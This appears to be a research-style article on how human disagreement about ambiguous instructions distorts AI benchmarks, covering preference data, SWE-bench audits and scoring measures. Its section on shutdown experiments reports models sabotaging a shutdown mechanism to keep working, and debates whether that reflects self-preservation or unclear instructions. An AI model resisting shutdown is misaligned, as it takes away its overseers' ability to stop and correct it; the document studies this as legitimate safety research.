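Much of the disagreement about requests, like that in NLI, doesn't seem to come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than three quarters of the disagreements at least partly to factors such as length, complexity or underspecified requests. Jiang and de Marneffe traced most disagreement in NLI to the sentences themselves, whereas a large part of the disagreement about requests arises because people who understand the words in the same way want different things from a response.

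Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on the two datasets and found that the models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote didn't fix the problem. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to adopt one reading of an unclear request as confidently as if it were the only one.

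### The same people, asked in two ways

Annotators may also change their judgments when the question changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev used 720 conversations from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, each with two possible responses. Their 33 annotators, all from a graduate computer science course, judged the same material twice. In one round they rated each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and said how much better it was. Two annotators judged each item.

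Agreement was about the same in both rounds, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 when people rated responses separately and 0.43 when they compared them. This would surprise the many developers who believe that people compare responses more reliably than they rate them.

More surprisingly, asking an annotator in a different way changed the choice about as often as asking a different annotator. When comparing responses directly, two annotators made the same choice (one response, the other, or neither) on 59 per cent of the items. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred each annotator's preferences from her separate ratings, these matched her own direct comparisons on only 60 per cent. After correction for chance, though, annotators agreed with themselves somewhat better (0.50) than with each other (0.40).

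Dsouza and Kovatchev then looked for items that people find hard however the question is asked. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators' scores differed by at least three points, which happened for about 10 per cent of the separate ratings and 13 per cent of the comparisons. The two sets contained mostly different items, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Unrelated sets of similar size would score between 0.1 and 0.2. The ambiguous items overlapped even less, below 0.07, with those on which pairs of small language models disagreed. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous", and that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item.

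Part of the low overlap, however, comes from the difference between the two measures. Suppose a strict annotator rates two responses 1 and 2, and a generous one rates them 4 and 5. Their ratings differ by three points on each response, so the item counts as ambiguous in the rating round, yet they agree about which response is better. The annotators' request was also underspecified, because Dsouza and Kovatchev asked them to judge "quality" and deliberately left it undefined so that people would interpret it in their own way. Some annotators may have thought mainly of accuracy and others of harmlessness, and one person's idea of quality could shift between rounds.

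The result is therefore a reason not to treat disagreement over a rating as evidence that people disagree about what the request means. Londoners and Glaswegians should differ over "next Friday" whether they rate two bookings separately or compare them. A disagreement that disappears when researchers ask the question differently more likely came from how they asked it.

### A bug report and a hidden test

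Programming is the clearest practical case of instructions with disputed meanings, because automatic tests accept or reject the result. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of bug reports and requests for changes (*issues*) from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code, edits the code, and then has to pass tests it hasn't seen. Developers wrote those tests to check the change the project made, so the tests may reject another reasonable change.

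In one issue, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function accepts an option called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. A programmer could reasonably make the option work, remove it, or decide that the behaviour was intended. The hidden test required the function to warn users that the option would be removed, in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

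OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such problems. OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python and had three of them review each of 1,699 problems. Each reviewer scored from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or 3 meant that the problem should be discarded. At least one reviewer gave such a score for underspecification on 38.3 per cent of the problems, and for unfair tests on 61.1 per cent. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the problems and chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

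The 38.3 per cent includes every issue that at least one of three developers found unclear, whether or not the other two agreed. The average developer could have objected to anywhere from 13 per cent of the issues, if no two ever objected to the same one, to 38 per cent, if all three always agreed. The announcement gives no agreement rate to narrow this range. OpenAI chose this strict rule because reviewers easily miss problems, and accepted that it would discard some good issues.

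The 2024 reviewers still missed many faulty problems. By early 2026 the best models solved about 80 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent), which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. All 82 had passed the review by three developers in 2024.

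OpenAI sorted the faults by what the tests did wrong:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5 per cent of the audited problems) enforce a detail of the original solution. One issue asked a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions. Solutions that used another name failed.
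- **Wide tests** (18.8 per cent) check for something that the issue doesn't request. In a mathematics library, one change had fixed three separate bugs. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- **Other faults** made up the remaining 5.1 per cent.

Tests enforced something unstated in 54.3 per cent of the audited problems, but programmers wouldn't necessarily disagree about what all those issues meant. The purpose of the request about type hints is clear, and its author presumably wouldn't have cared what the function was called. With the three bugs, the benchmark's creators had left out two of the requests, and nobody could infer them from the third. The "copy" option is different because programmers could understand the user's complaint in several ways. OpenAI's categories don't separate cases like this from arbitrary requirements, so the audit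 doesn't show how often people would have made a different choice from the one the test enforced.

The 138 problems also don't represent the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked them because o3 often failed them. Faults that make a problem unsolvable should be much rarer among the problems o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research institute, has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

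Sometimes a model passes one of these tests because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the option from a later version of the software. This gets the same score as a good guess about what the user wanted.

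### Adding the missing requirements

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a harder successor, which OpenAI recommended after its February audit. To try to prevent unfair failures, Scale AI added a list of requirements to each issue, taken from details of the original solution.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a forum post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, relying heavily on Claude's analysis. According to the post, the tasks' lists of requirements often included details that the tests didn't check, and many tests barely checked the requested behaviour. Extra requirements can settle what a request means, but following a detailed specification doesn't show that a model can understand the requests people normally write.

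OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, followed in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). A panel of software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

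The audit distinguishes four faults: overly strict tests (the earlier audit's "narrow" tests), underspecified prompts (its "wide" tests), misleading prompts, and tests that check too little. Only the first two involve an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. The instruction was clear, but a model that followed it failed the test.

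Tests that check too little instead let incomplete solutions pass. They were the main fault in 4.1 per cent of the public set according to the agents' review and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. Excluding these tasks, the two totals are about 23 and 25 per cent. Roughly a quarter of the tasks therefore have a strict test, an underspecified prompt or a misleading prompt, so the share with an unstated requirement is somewhat lower.

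The reviewers also had to decide what counts as underspecified. OpenAI gave its agents access to each project's code because nearby code and the project's conventions often settle what an issue leaves open. For example, if every similar function in a project gives a warning before an option disappears, a careful programmer will probably add one. Reviewers have to judge how much of this to expect a model to work out. The engineers' choice of fault overlapped with the agents' in only 74 per cent of cases, even with the code available.

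### Three disagreements in 599

Experts can agree almost perfectly about whether a program has understood an instruction, if enough has been settled in advance. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate English requirements into *temporal logic*, a formal notation for what must happen next, eventually or always. The version used in the paper can also express what an agent or group of agents can guarantee regardless of what others do. One requirement states that a drone can make sure it gets back to base "sooner or later" and that "the rover can too".

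Two experts independently judged 599 translations and initially disagreed about three, for a kappa of 0.99. After discussion, they agreed on two of the three. Aruta and colleagues had chosen to include many translations on which automatic judges disagreed, so the set wasn't unusually easy to judge. Six language models judged the same translations and agreed with the experts on between 51 and 82 per cent of them.

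The two experts agreed so often partly because they had a narrower question to answer. Specialists had already written a reference formula for each English sentence, so the experts only had to judge whether the model's formula expressed the same thing, not decide what the sentence meant. In Ana's case, this would be like asking a Londoner and a Glaswegian whether a booking for 16 October matches the answer "Friday of the following calendar week". They would agree that it does, whatever they thought Ana meant.

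The formal notation also removed vagueness. "Sooner or later" can make a person wonder how long is too long, but the corresponding symbol means only that the event happens at some point. A written convention covered each difficult construction, so "the rover can too" always means that the rover can guarantee its own return. Most of the constructions that Aruta and colleagues call ambiguous likewise have one sensible reading and are difficult mainly for a program.

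When Aruta and colleagues recognised two readings of a sentence, they put both in the answer key rather than choosing one, and they required the model to produce both. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" has one formula in which each rover can guarantee this alone and another in which the rovers guarantee it together.

But an appendix to the same paper gives two other readings of the sentence, neither of which is in the answer key. One is that each rover can avoid some hazardous area, perhaps a different one for each rover, and the other is that there is a single hazardous area that all the rovers can avoid. The experts' near-perfect agreement shows that they could apply the key consistently, but it doesn't test whether the key contains every reading.

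Most instructions to an assistant can't be handled this way. People don't follow a fixed convention when they write them, and if a request to book a room could mean either of two Fridays, reserving the room on both is not a correct answer.

### Was the model resisting shutdown?

What a safety experiment seems to show can also depend on a disputed reading of an instruction. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut its machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued. Palisade described this as resistance to shutdown, but the models also had an instruction to finish the problems, and stopping would have broken it.

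Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Researchers varied what the model was told and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice with no earlier warning | 7% |
| Earlier warning that it must comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Earlier instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
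| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No warning, and shutdown only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. The DeepMind team concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour in this environment better than a drive for self-preservation does, though it doesn't rule out such a drive.

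The 7 per cent figure needs careful reading because the researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. They counted a model that first saved its results or tried to submit its answers early as non-compliant. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. A reader could quite reasonably take the original instructions to allow the model to hand in its work before stopping.

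The wording that brought compliance to 100 per cent gave shutdown priority, but it also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement from 84 per cent may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* gives several versions, including one that says allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and also reports that the clarity of the instruction mattered. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment, it worked less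 well than their own. They take this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and it also means that stating the priority wasn't always enough.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic objects that a model which obeys a clear order to stop may still have reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. That reasoning is what worries the critic, who argues that the clearer instruction overrides it without showing that it was absent. Someone replied that the experiment is evidence only of a model avoiding shutdown to finish the task it was just given, not of one that has come to seek its own survival in general. The critic sees little difference, because a model that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

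Ambiguity is a good explanation of what happened in the runs without a warning, where the model had two instructions and nothing to show which took priority. It is a weaker explanation where the model had been told to allow the shutdown. One of Palisade's versions adds "even if you have not completed the task", which makes clear that allowing the shutdown takes priority over finishing the task. Most people would probably read that only one way. Gemini may still not have taken the notice as sincere. In 89 per cent of the runs where it had a warning and didn't comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

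DeepMind's post doesn't report a survey of how people would read the instructions. If most readers of the original version thought the maths took priority, scoring every delay as resistance would penalise the model for reading the instructions as they did. The 7 per cent would be much harder to excuse if most thought a shutdown notice always takes priority.

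## How much does a disputed answer key distort a score?

When people disagree about what a request means, the answer key still records only one reading, and a model that takes the other loses the point. How much this distorts the score depends on how many requests people disagree about, how evenly they split, and how many annotators voted on each request.

### A test of 1,000 instructions

Suppose everyone reads 700 of the 1,000 instructions the same way. The other 300, like Ana's message about "next Friday", each have two valid readings, and 60 per cent of the population takes one while 40 per cent takes the other. Five annotators, picked at random from that population, label each instruction, and the majority's choice goes into the key.

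On a split instruction, the key contains the population's majority reading if three, four or five of the annotators choose it. The probability of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

So on average the key has the more popular reading for about 205 of the 300 split instructions and the less popular one for about 95. Four models would then score as follows:

| Model | Clear instructions matched (of 700) | Split instructions matched (of 300) | Score |
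|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority reading | 700 | 205 | 90.5% |
| Picks between the two readings at random | 700 | 150 | 85.0% |
| Always takes the minority reading | 700 | 95 | 79.5% |
| Takes the majority reading, but misreads 5% of clear instructions | 665 | 205 | 87.0% |

The top three models misread no instructions, yet their scores differ by up to 11 points. The model in the last row gets 35 clear instructions wrong and still scores more than seven points higher than the model that makes no mistakes but takes the minority reading of disputed instructions.

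If a different person answered each instruction, always understood the clear ones and took the majority reading of a split one 60 per cent of the time, the average score would be 86.1 per cent. A model that misreads one clear instruction in twenty would therefore appear slightly better than people who misread no clear instructions.

All these scores are averages over the keys that such panels might produce. With any particular key, the top model's score would typically be about 0.8 points above or below its average. If the designer recruited five new annotators per instruction from the same population, the new annotators' key would differ from the original on about 130 of the 1,000 instructions.

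### The ceiling and the shrinkage

Let s be the share of split instructions and q the probability that the key has the majority reading on one of them. The best score a model can expect is

ceiling = 1 − s × (1 − q)

which here is 1 − 0.3 × 0.317, or 90.5 per cent. A model can beat this by luck. If it does so regularly, it has probably learned the habits of these particular annotators, or seen the key.

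*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a related theorem. The highest expected accuracy against a key with errors is 1 minus the share of wrong entries, and a flawless classifier reaches it. The theorem assumes that errors depend only on the correct label, and that the correct label is more likely to be in the key than any particular wrong one. The first assumption fails in the invented test, where all the errors are on split instructions. The maximum is still the same, because the majority reading remains the best guess for each instruction. But the theorem guarantees only that a flawless classifier ranks first, not that the others are in the right order.

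A disputed key also makes models look more alike. Suppose a model takes the majority reading on a share r of the split instructions. It matches the key when both have the majority reading or both have the minority one, so its expected accuracy on these instructions is

r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × r

If two models differ in r by some amount, their accuracies differ by only (2q − 1) times that amount. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor for comparing any two classifiers that choose between two labels. In the invented test the factor is 0.365, so a model that takes the majority reading 10 percentage points more often than another scores 3.7 points higher on the split instructions and 1.1 points higher on the whole test. The same 10-point difference on the clear instructions would produce a 7-point difference on the whole test.

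When the population divides evenly, q is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so the split instructions can't distinguish between the models. With three labels, as in NLI, the factor becomes (3q − 1) / 2 if the wrong entries divide equally between the other two labels.

### What more annotators change

With more annotators, the key follows the population's majority more often. The scores of the four models then change like this:

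| Annotators per instruction | Key has the majority reading | Majority reader | Random picker | Minority reader | Majority reader with 5% misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 68% | 90.5% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| 21 | 83% | 94.8% | 85.0% | 75.2% | 91.3% |
| 101 | 98% | 99.4% | 85.0% | 70.6% | 95.9% |

Adding annotators is an improvement if "correct" means the reading that most people give, because the ceiling rises towards 100 per cent and the shrinkage nearly disappears. But it also increases the penalty for taking a valid minority reading. With 101 annotators, the model that makes no errors but takes the minority reading scores 25 points below the model that misreads clear instructions.

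If "correct" means what the speaker intended, adding annotators can make the score less accurate. Suppose speakers intend each reading as often as readers choose it, so that 40 per cent of people who write an instruction like Ana's mean the less popular date. The majority reader then does what the speaker wanted on 88 per cent of all instructions, and the minority reader on 82 per cent. A key with one annotator per instruction gives these same scores on average, because a random annotator is as likely to choose each reading as a random speaker is to intend it. With 101 annotators per instruction, the measured difference grows from six points to 29.

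A designer can also use labels to cover more instructions instead of collecting more votes on each one. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, a test is most likely to identify the better of two classifiers if each item has a single label. On items where annotators split 60/40, the expected gap between the classifiers' scores is 1.8 times as large with five labels per item as with one (0.365 compared with 0.2). But using those labels on five times as many items makes the gap 2.2 times as large relative to random variation, which falls with the square root of the number of items. The proof covers tasks with two possible labels and takes the majority of the whole population as correct. It assumes that new items cost little and that each annotator is right more often than not.

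Majority votes on the correct label can be hard to reproduce. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find probable errors in the answer keys of ten well-known datasets and had five crowd workers check each suspect label. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, repeated the votes for nine of the datasets with new workers. On film reviews, the original and new majorities agreed 59 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha between the two sets of majorities was about 0.07 for all three text datasets and between 0.38 and 0.58 for the six image datasets.

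These figures are weak evidence about ordinary items, because the algorithm had picked out the ones most likely to cause trouble. They do show that a vote adds little when individual workers hardly agree. Using better-qualified workers helped more. In a pilot with 100 items per dataset, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.64 for Amazon product reviews, though it barely changed for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Qualifications can prevent careless or confused answers, but highly qualified workers may still interpret an ambiguous instruction differently.

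### People and models against two keys

ChaosNLI shows how much a real comparison between people and models can depend on the answer key. Its NLI pairs have an old key from five annotators and a new one from 100. Nie and colleagues checked how often the majority label from a separate group of annotators matched each key, and compared this group with several language models. RoBERTa-large, released in 2019, was usually the most accurate of the models.

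| Items | Key | Fresh panel's majority | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Old | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| SNLI | New | 94% | 78.7% |
| MNLI | Old | 66% | 67.4% |
| MNLI | New | 86% | 63.5% |
| Choice between two explanations | Old | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Choice between two explanations | New | 97% | 83.7% |

On the MNLI items, the model appears level with people when both are scored against the old key, and more than 22 points behind when both are scored against the new one. The model's answers and the panel's were the same in both comparisons. The old key was too unreliable on these contested pairs to reveal the difference.

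The human figures are rough because they rest on 200 items from each part of the dataset. A figure of 66 per cent could easily be six or seven points off, so the model's small lead on the old key is not evidence that it does better than people. The gap on the new key is far too large to be sampling error.

But that 22-point gap is between the model and a panel, so it doesn't show how the model compares with an individual person. The panel's answer is the most common one among 100 people, which hides slips and minority readings, while the model gives a single answer. In the invented test, one person would match the 101-annotator key on about 60 per cent of the split instructions, and a fresh panel of 101 would match it on about 96 per cent. A fair comparison would compare the model with individual people as well as with a panel.

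All nine models in the study lost accuracy on MNLI when the new key replaced the old one, even though the human panel gained 20 points. The models had trained on labels from the original SNLI and MNLI projects, so they may have learned how MNLI's original annotators separated "true" from "probably true". The evidence for this is mixed, because all nine gained accuracy on SNLI with the new key.

Nie and colleagues also sorted the NLI pairs by how much people agreed on their labels. The models' accuracy was about 0.9 on the pairs with the most agreement and about 0.5 on those with the least, where some models did no better than always giving the most common label. Most of the models' errors were therefore on pairs that people dispute. Nie and colleagues question whether improving on those pairs is useful, since predicting the winner of a nearly even vote is mostly guesswork.

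The disputed items matter more for today's models, which are much stronger than these. Once a model gets nearly all the clear items right, most of the points it still loses come from disagreement about the key.

### Does the ranking survive?

Because all models face the same key, its errors lower every score but, on average, preserve the ranking if they are unrelated to the models' habits. The better model's lead is multiplied by 2q − 1, which is positive whenever the key is right more than half the time, so the lead shrinks but does not reverse.

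The nine models' results partly support the reply. On MNLI, their order was nearly the same under both keys. Under the new key, ALBERT rose from sixth place to third on SNLI and overtook RoBERTa-large for first place in the task with two explanations.

The reply fails when the key's errors favour one model. Only the items where exactly one of two models is correct affect their ranking. Dorner and Hardt treat these items in two groups, which gives

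expected lead of the better model = (2q₁ − 1) × n₁ − (2q₂ − 1) × n₂

Here n₁ is the number of items that only the better model gets right, and q₁ is the probability that the key is right on each one. n₂ and q₂ are the same quantities for items that only the worse model gets right. If q₁ is at least as large as q₂, the better model stays ahead on average.

Suppose only the better model is right on 90 items and only the worse model is right on 60, for a true lead of 30. If the key is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups of items, the lead shrinks to 18. But if each annotator is right 65 per cent of the time on the 90 items and 95 per cent of the time on the 60, a key with one label per item puts the worse model ahead by 27. With five annotators per item, the worse model is still ahead by about 12, and it takes more annotators to restore the correct order: with 21, the better model leads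 by about 16.

A disputed answer key could favour the weaker of two models if that model and the annotators share a shortcut. For example, nearly everyone who labelled one ChaosNLI item overlooked the unsupported words "said the report". Under a strict rule, a model that accounts for those words is correct, but it loses the point to a model that only checks which words the two texts share. Adding annotators doesn't help in such a case, because most of them make the same mistake.

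Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that correcting the answer key left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But the ranking changed considerably on the images where crowd workers had agreed on a different label from the original one, about 3 per cent of the test. On these images, NASNet, a large model, came first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce the systematic errors in the labels more closely.

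Part of that reversal may come from how they found the images. The algorithm used the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, to flag suspect labels and propose corrections. This favours models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. The corrected labels are also uncertain. When Wong and colleagues repeated the votes on the suspect ImageNet labels, the majority verdict changed for 28 per cent of them, although this time without the example images that the original workers had seen. So the reversal is good evidence that models can reproduce errors in an answer key, but weaker evidence about which models do so most.

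Language models also agree with some annotators more than others. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three openly available models judge pairs of responses from MultiPref, where two of the four annotators for each pair were crowd workers and two were screened experts. All three models agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on items where a model gave consistent answers and by 2.2 to 4.3 points on all items. An answer key made by crowd workers would therefore give these models a small advantage unrelated to the quality of their judgment. Jha doesn't know the cause, and withdrew an earlier explanation that the data contradicted.

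Even without such an advantage, changing the annotators can reorder models whose scores are close. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. Experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of them, though these disagreements may be as much about taste as about what a request means. The six models in the dataset still ranked in the same order under both sets of labels.

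That stability was partly luck. Changing the annotators moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, and two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha repeatedly resampled the items, at least one model changed places in 28 per cent of the samples. Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models over the same range of scores would have an 86 per cent chance of changing, and that a ranking of twenty would almost certainly change. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that changing the annotators affects each model independently, and Jha had only six models to check them with.

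The method of combining votes also affects how stable a ranking is. *STABLEVAL* (2026) examines MT-Bench, another collection of human judgments about six models' responses, in which annotators were unanimous on only 16.6 per cent of responses. When the researchers kept only some of the annotators, rankings based on majority votes changed more than those from two methods that estimate how reliable each annotator is, one of which the paper itself proposes.

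## How can a reading be scored when people disagree about it?

An answer key with one date for "next Friday" counts everyone who chose the other date as wrong. A test designer can avoid this by comparing a model with the whole spread of human answers, accepting any reading that makes sense, finding out what the writer meant, giving credit for asking a clarifying question, or dropping the disputed requests. These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

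### Comparing a model with the crowd

A designer can keep the whole label distribution and compare it with the probabilities that a model gives to each reading. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators think Ana means the 16th and 40 per cent think she means the 9th, while a model gives the 16th a probability of 90 per cent. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how badly the model's probabilities, q, predict the annotators' shares, p:

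KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over the labels. For Ana's message it is 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about 0.31.

KL is infinite if the model gives no probability at all to a reading that even one annotator chose, and its value changes if p and q trade places. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m)), where m = ½ × (p + q)

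Here the average is 75 per cent for the 16th and 25 per cent for the 9th, and the distance is √(½ × 0.054 + ½ × 0.072), or 0.25. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. Distributions with no label in common have a distance of 1 with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.83 with natural logarithms, which Nie and colleagues seem to have used for ChaosNLI.

A simpler measure, the *Manhattan distance*, adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The three measures compare as follows when annotators split 60/40:

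| Model's probability for the 16th | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.40 | 0.8 |

A model that assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the 16th would book the 9th and be marked wrong under a majority key. But by all three measures, it is closer to the annotators than a model that assigns 90 per cent to the 16th.

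On ChaosNLI, the average distance between separate panels of 100 people was 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the set of items. The best models of 2020 were 0.21 from the annotators when choosing between two explanations, 0.22 on the SNLI pairs and 0.31 on the MNLI pairs. On MNLI, none of the nine models did better than assigning equal probability to the three labels.

The human figures are about as low as they could be, because sampling alone would put two panels of 100 from the same population about 0.04 apart on average if people use two labels, and about 0.06 apart if all three are common. The models were trained to predict a single label, so their training did not reward them for matching the split in human labels.

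Accuracy predicted this distance poorly. On both sets of NLI pairs, DistilBERT, a deliberately small model, had the lowest accuracy of the nine models but also the lowest KL divergence.

### What newer systems reach

Learning with Disagreements is a public contest for programs that predict how annotators differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which had 15 teams. That edition used four datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and NLI, and the NLI data were the first-round labels from VariErr. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, or the label each annotator had chosen.

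On the NLI items, the best system's average distance from the annotators' distribution was 0.233. A system that gave every item the most common distribution in the training data would have scored 0.595. When predicting each annotator's labels, the best system had an error rate of 12 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for always predicting the most frequent label.

These distances aren't comparable with the ones from ChaosNLI. The contest used a version of the Manhattan distance adapted to annotators who can choose several labels, and only four people had labelled the items. The winning system had learned from other labels by those same four people and used the explanations they had written, which an assistant that receives a new request won't have. A system that used explanations written by a language model instead of the annotators scored 0.308, and the organisers' statistical test found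 no significant difference between it and the winner.

Individuals' labels were much harder to predict in the irony data, where 506 people had labelled posts in nine languages. Only one team did significantly better than always predicting the most frequent label, with an error rate of 28.9 per cent against 31.6. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well such systems would predict the labels of someone new.

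The three best teams overall predicted each annotator's label and then combined these predictions into a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, did this by showing a language model examples of each person's earlier labels. The overall winner, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), worked similarly. Examples of a person's labels greatly improved its predictions, but age, gender and other personal details hardly helped. Another team did gain from knowing nationality and ethnicity. An assistant would probably learn more about how Ana understands "next Friday" from a few of her past bookings than from her age.

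Earlier editions of the contest used *cross-entropy*, which is KL plus the entropy of the human labels. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it because later research found that it behaves counterintuitively. For example, a model that exactly predicts the 60/40 split over Ana's message gets a cross-entropy of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.11 for a model that is slightly off because it gives 90 per cent to a label everyone chose.

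The replacement also has to suit the labels. For rating scales, the contest used the *Wasserstein distance*, which penalizes probability more the further it is from where the annotators put it. That makes sense for ratings, where a 4 is nearly right if people gave a 5, but not for dates. Suppose annotators split 60/40 between the 16th and the 9th. A model that puts all its probability on Monday the 12th is 3.6 days away on average, while a model that puts it all on the 9th is 4.2 days away. The Monday booking would get the better score, even though it is wrong under both readings.

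### Should one assistant spread its bets?

The label distribution describes a population, but an assistant has to book a room on one day. If 60 per cent of people who write such a message mean the 16th and the rest mean the 9th, an assistant that always books the 16th is right 60 per cent of the time. One that picks at random in those proportions is right 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So even when a model's probabilities should match the crowd's, it should book the more likely day if it has to choose. The probabilities are still useful, because a 40 per cent chance of the 9th is a reason to ask which day the user means.

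A model with information about Ana shouldn't match the crowd's probabilities either. Suppose the information is that she is from London and that 80 per cent of Londoners would mean the 9th. If the model gives the 9th a probability of 80 per cent, its Jensen-Shannon distance from the general population is 0.29. That is worse than the 0.25 of the model that gave the 16th too high a probability, even though this model's estimate of what Ana wants is better.

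In their 2024 framework, Guerdan and colleagues make the related objection that training a model to match a label distribution assumes that the annotators resemble the people who will use the model, and that their labels contain no mistakes. Using the distribution as a test relies on the same assumptions. A distribution is less suitable as a target for an assistant, but it is a good target for a model that predicts how readers will understand a text, such as a model that warns Ana that her colleagues may turn up on different days.

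### Accepting any valid reading

Guerdan and colleagues give each item a *valid response set*, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. Their example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know the word as an insult from the Second World War and answer yes, so the set contains both answers. A model's score is the share of items on which its response is in the set. AmbiEnt's sets of labels would allow the same kind of scoring.

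In their simulation, a key with one correct response per item underestimated this score, and the error grew with the share of items that have several valid responses. In the invented test of 1,000 instructions, for example, the model that always takes the minority reading scored 79.5 per cent against a key from five annotators. All its readings are valid, so it scores 100 per cent by this method.

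Listing every valid response to every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues also propose estimating a range for the score from partial knowledge. For example, the model that misreads 5 per cent of the clear instructions disagrees with the key on 130 of the 1,000 instructions.

- If the designer knows only that about 300 instructions have two valid readings, all 130 disagreements might be valid second readings. The true score is then somewhere between 87 and 100 per cent. This is the *prevalence bound*, and the designer can get the 300 by examining a random sample.
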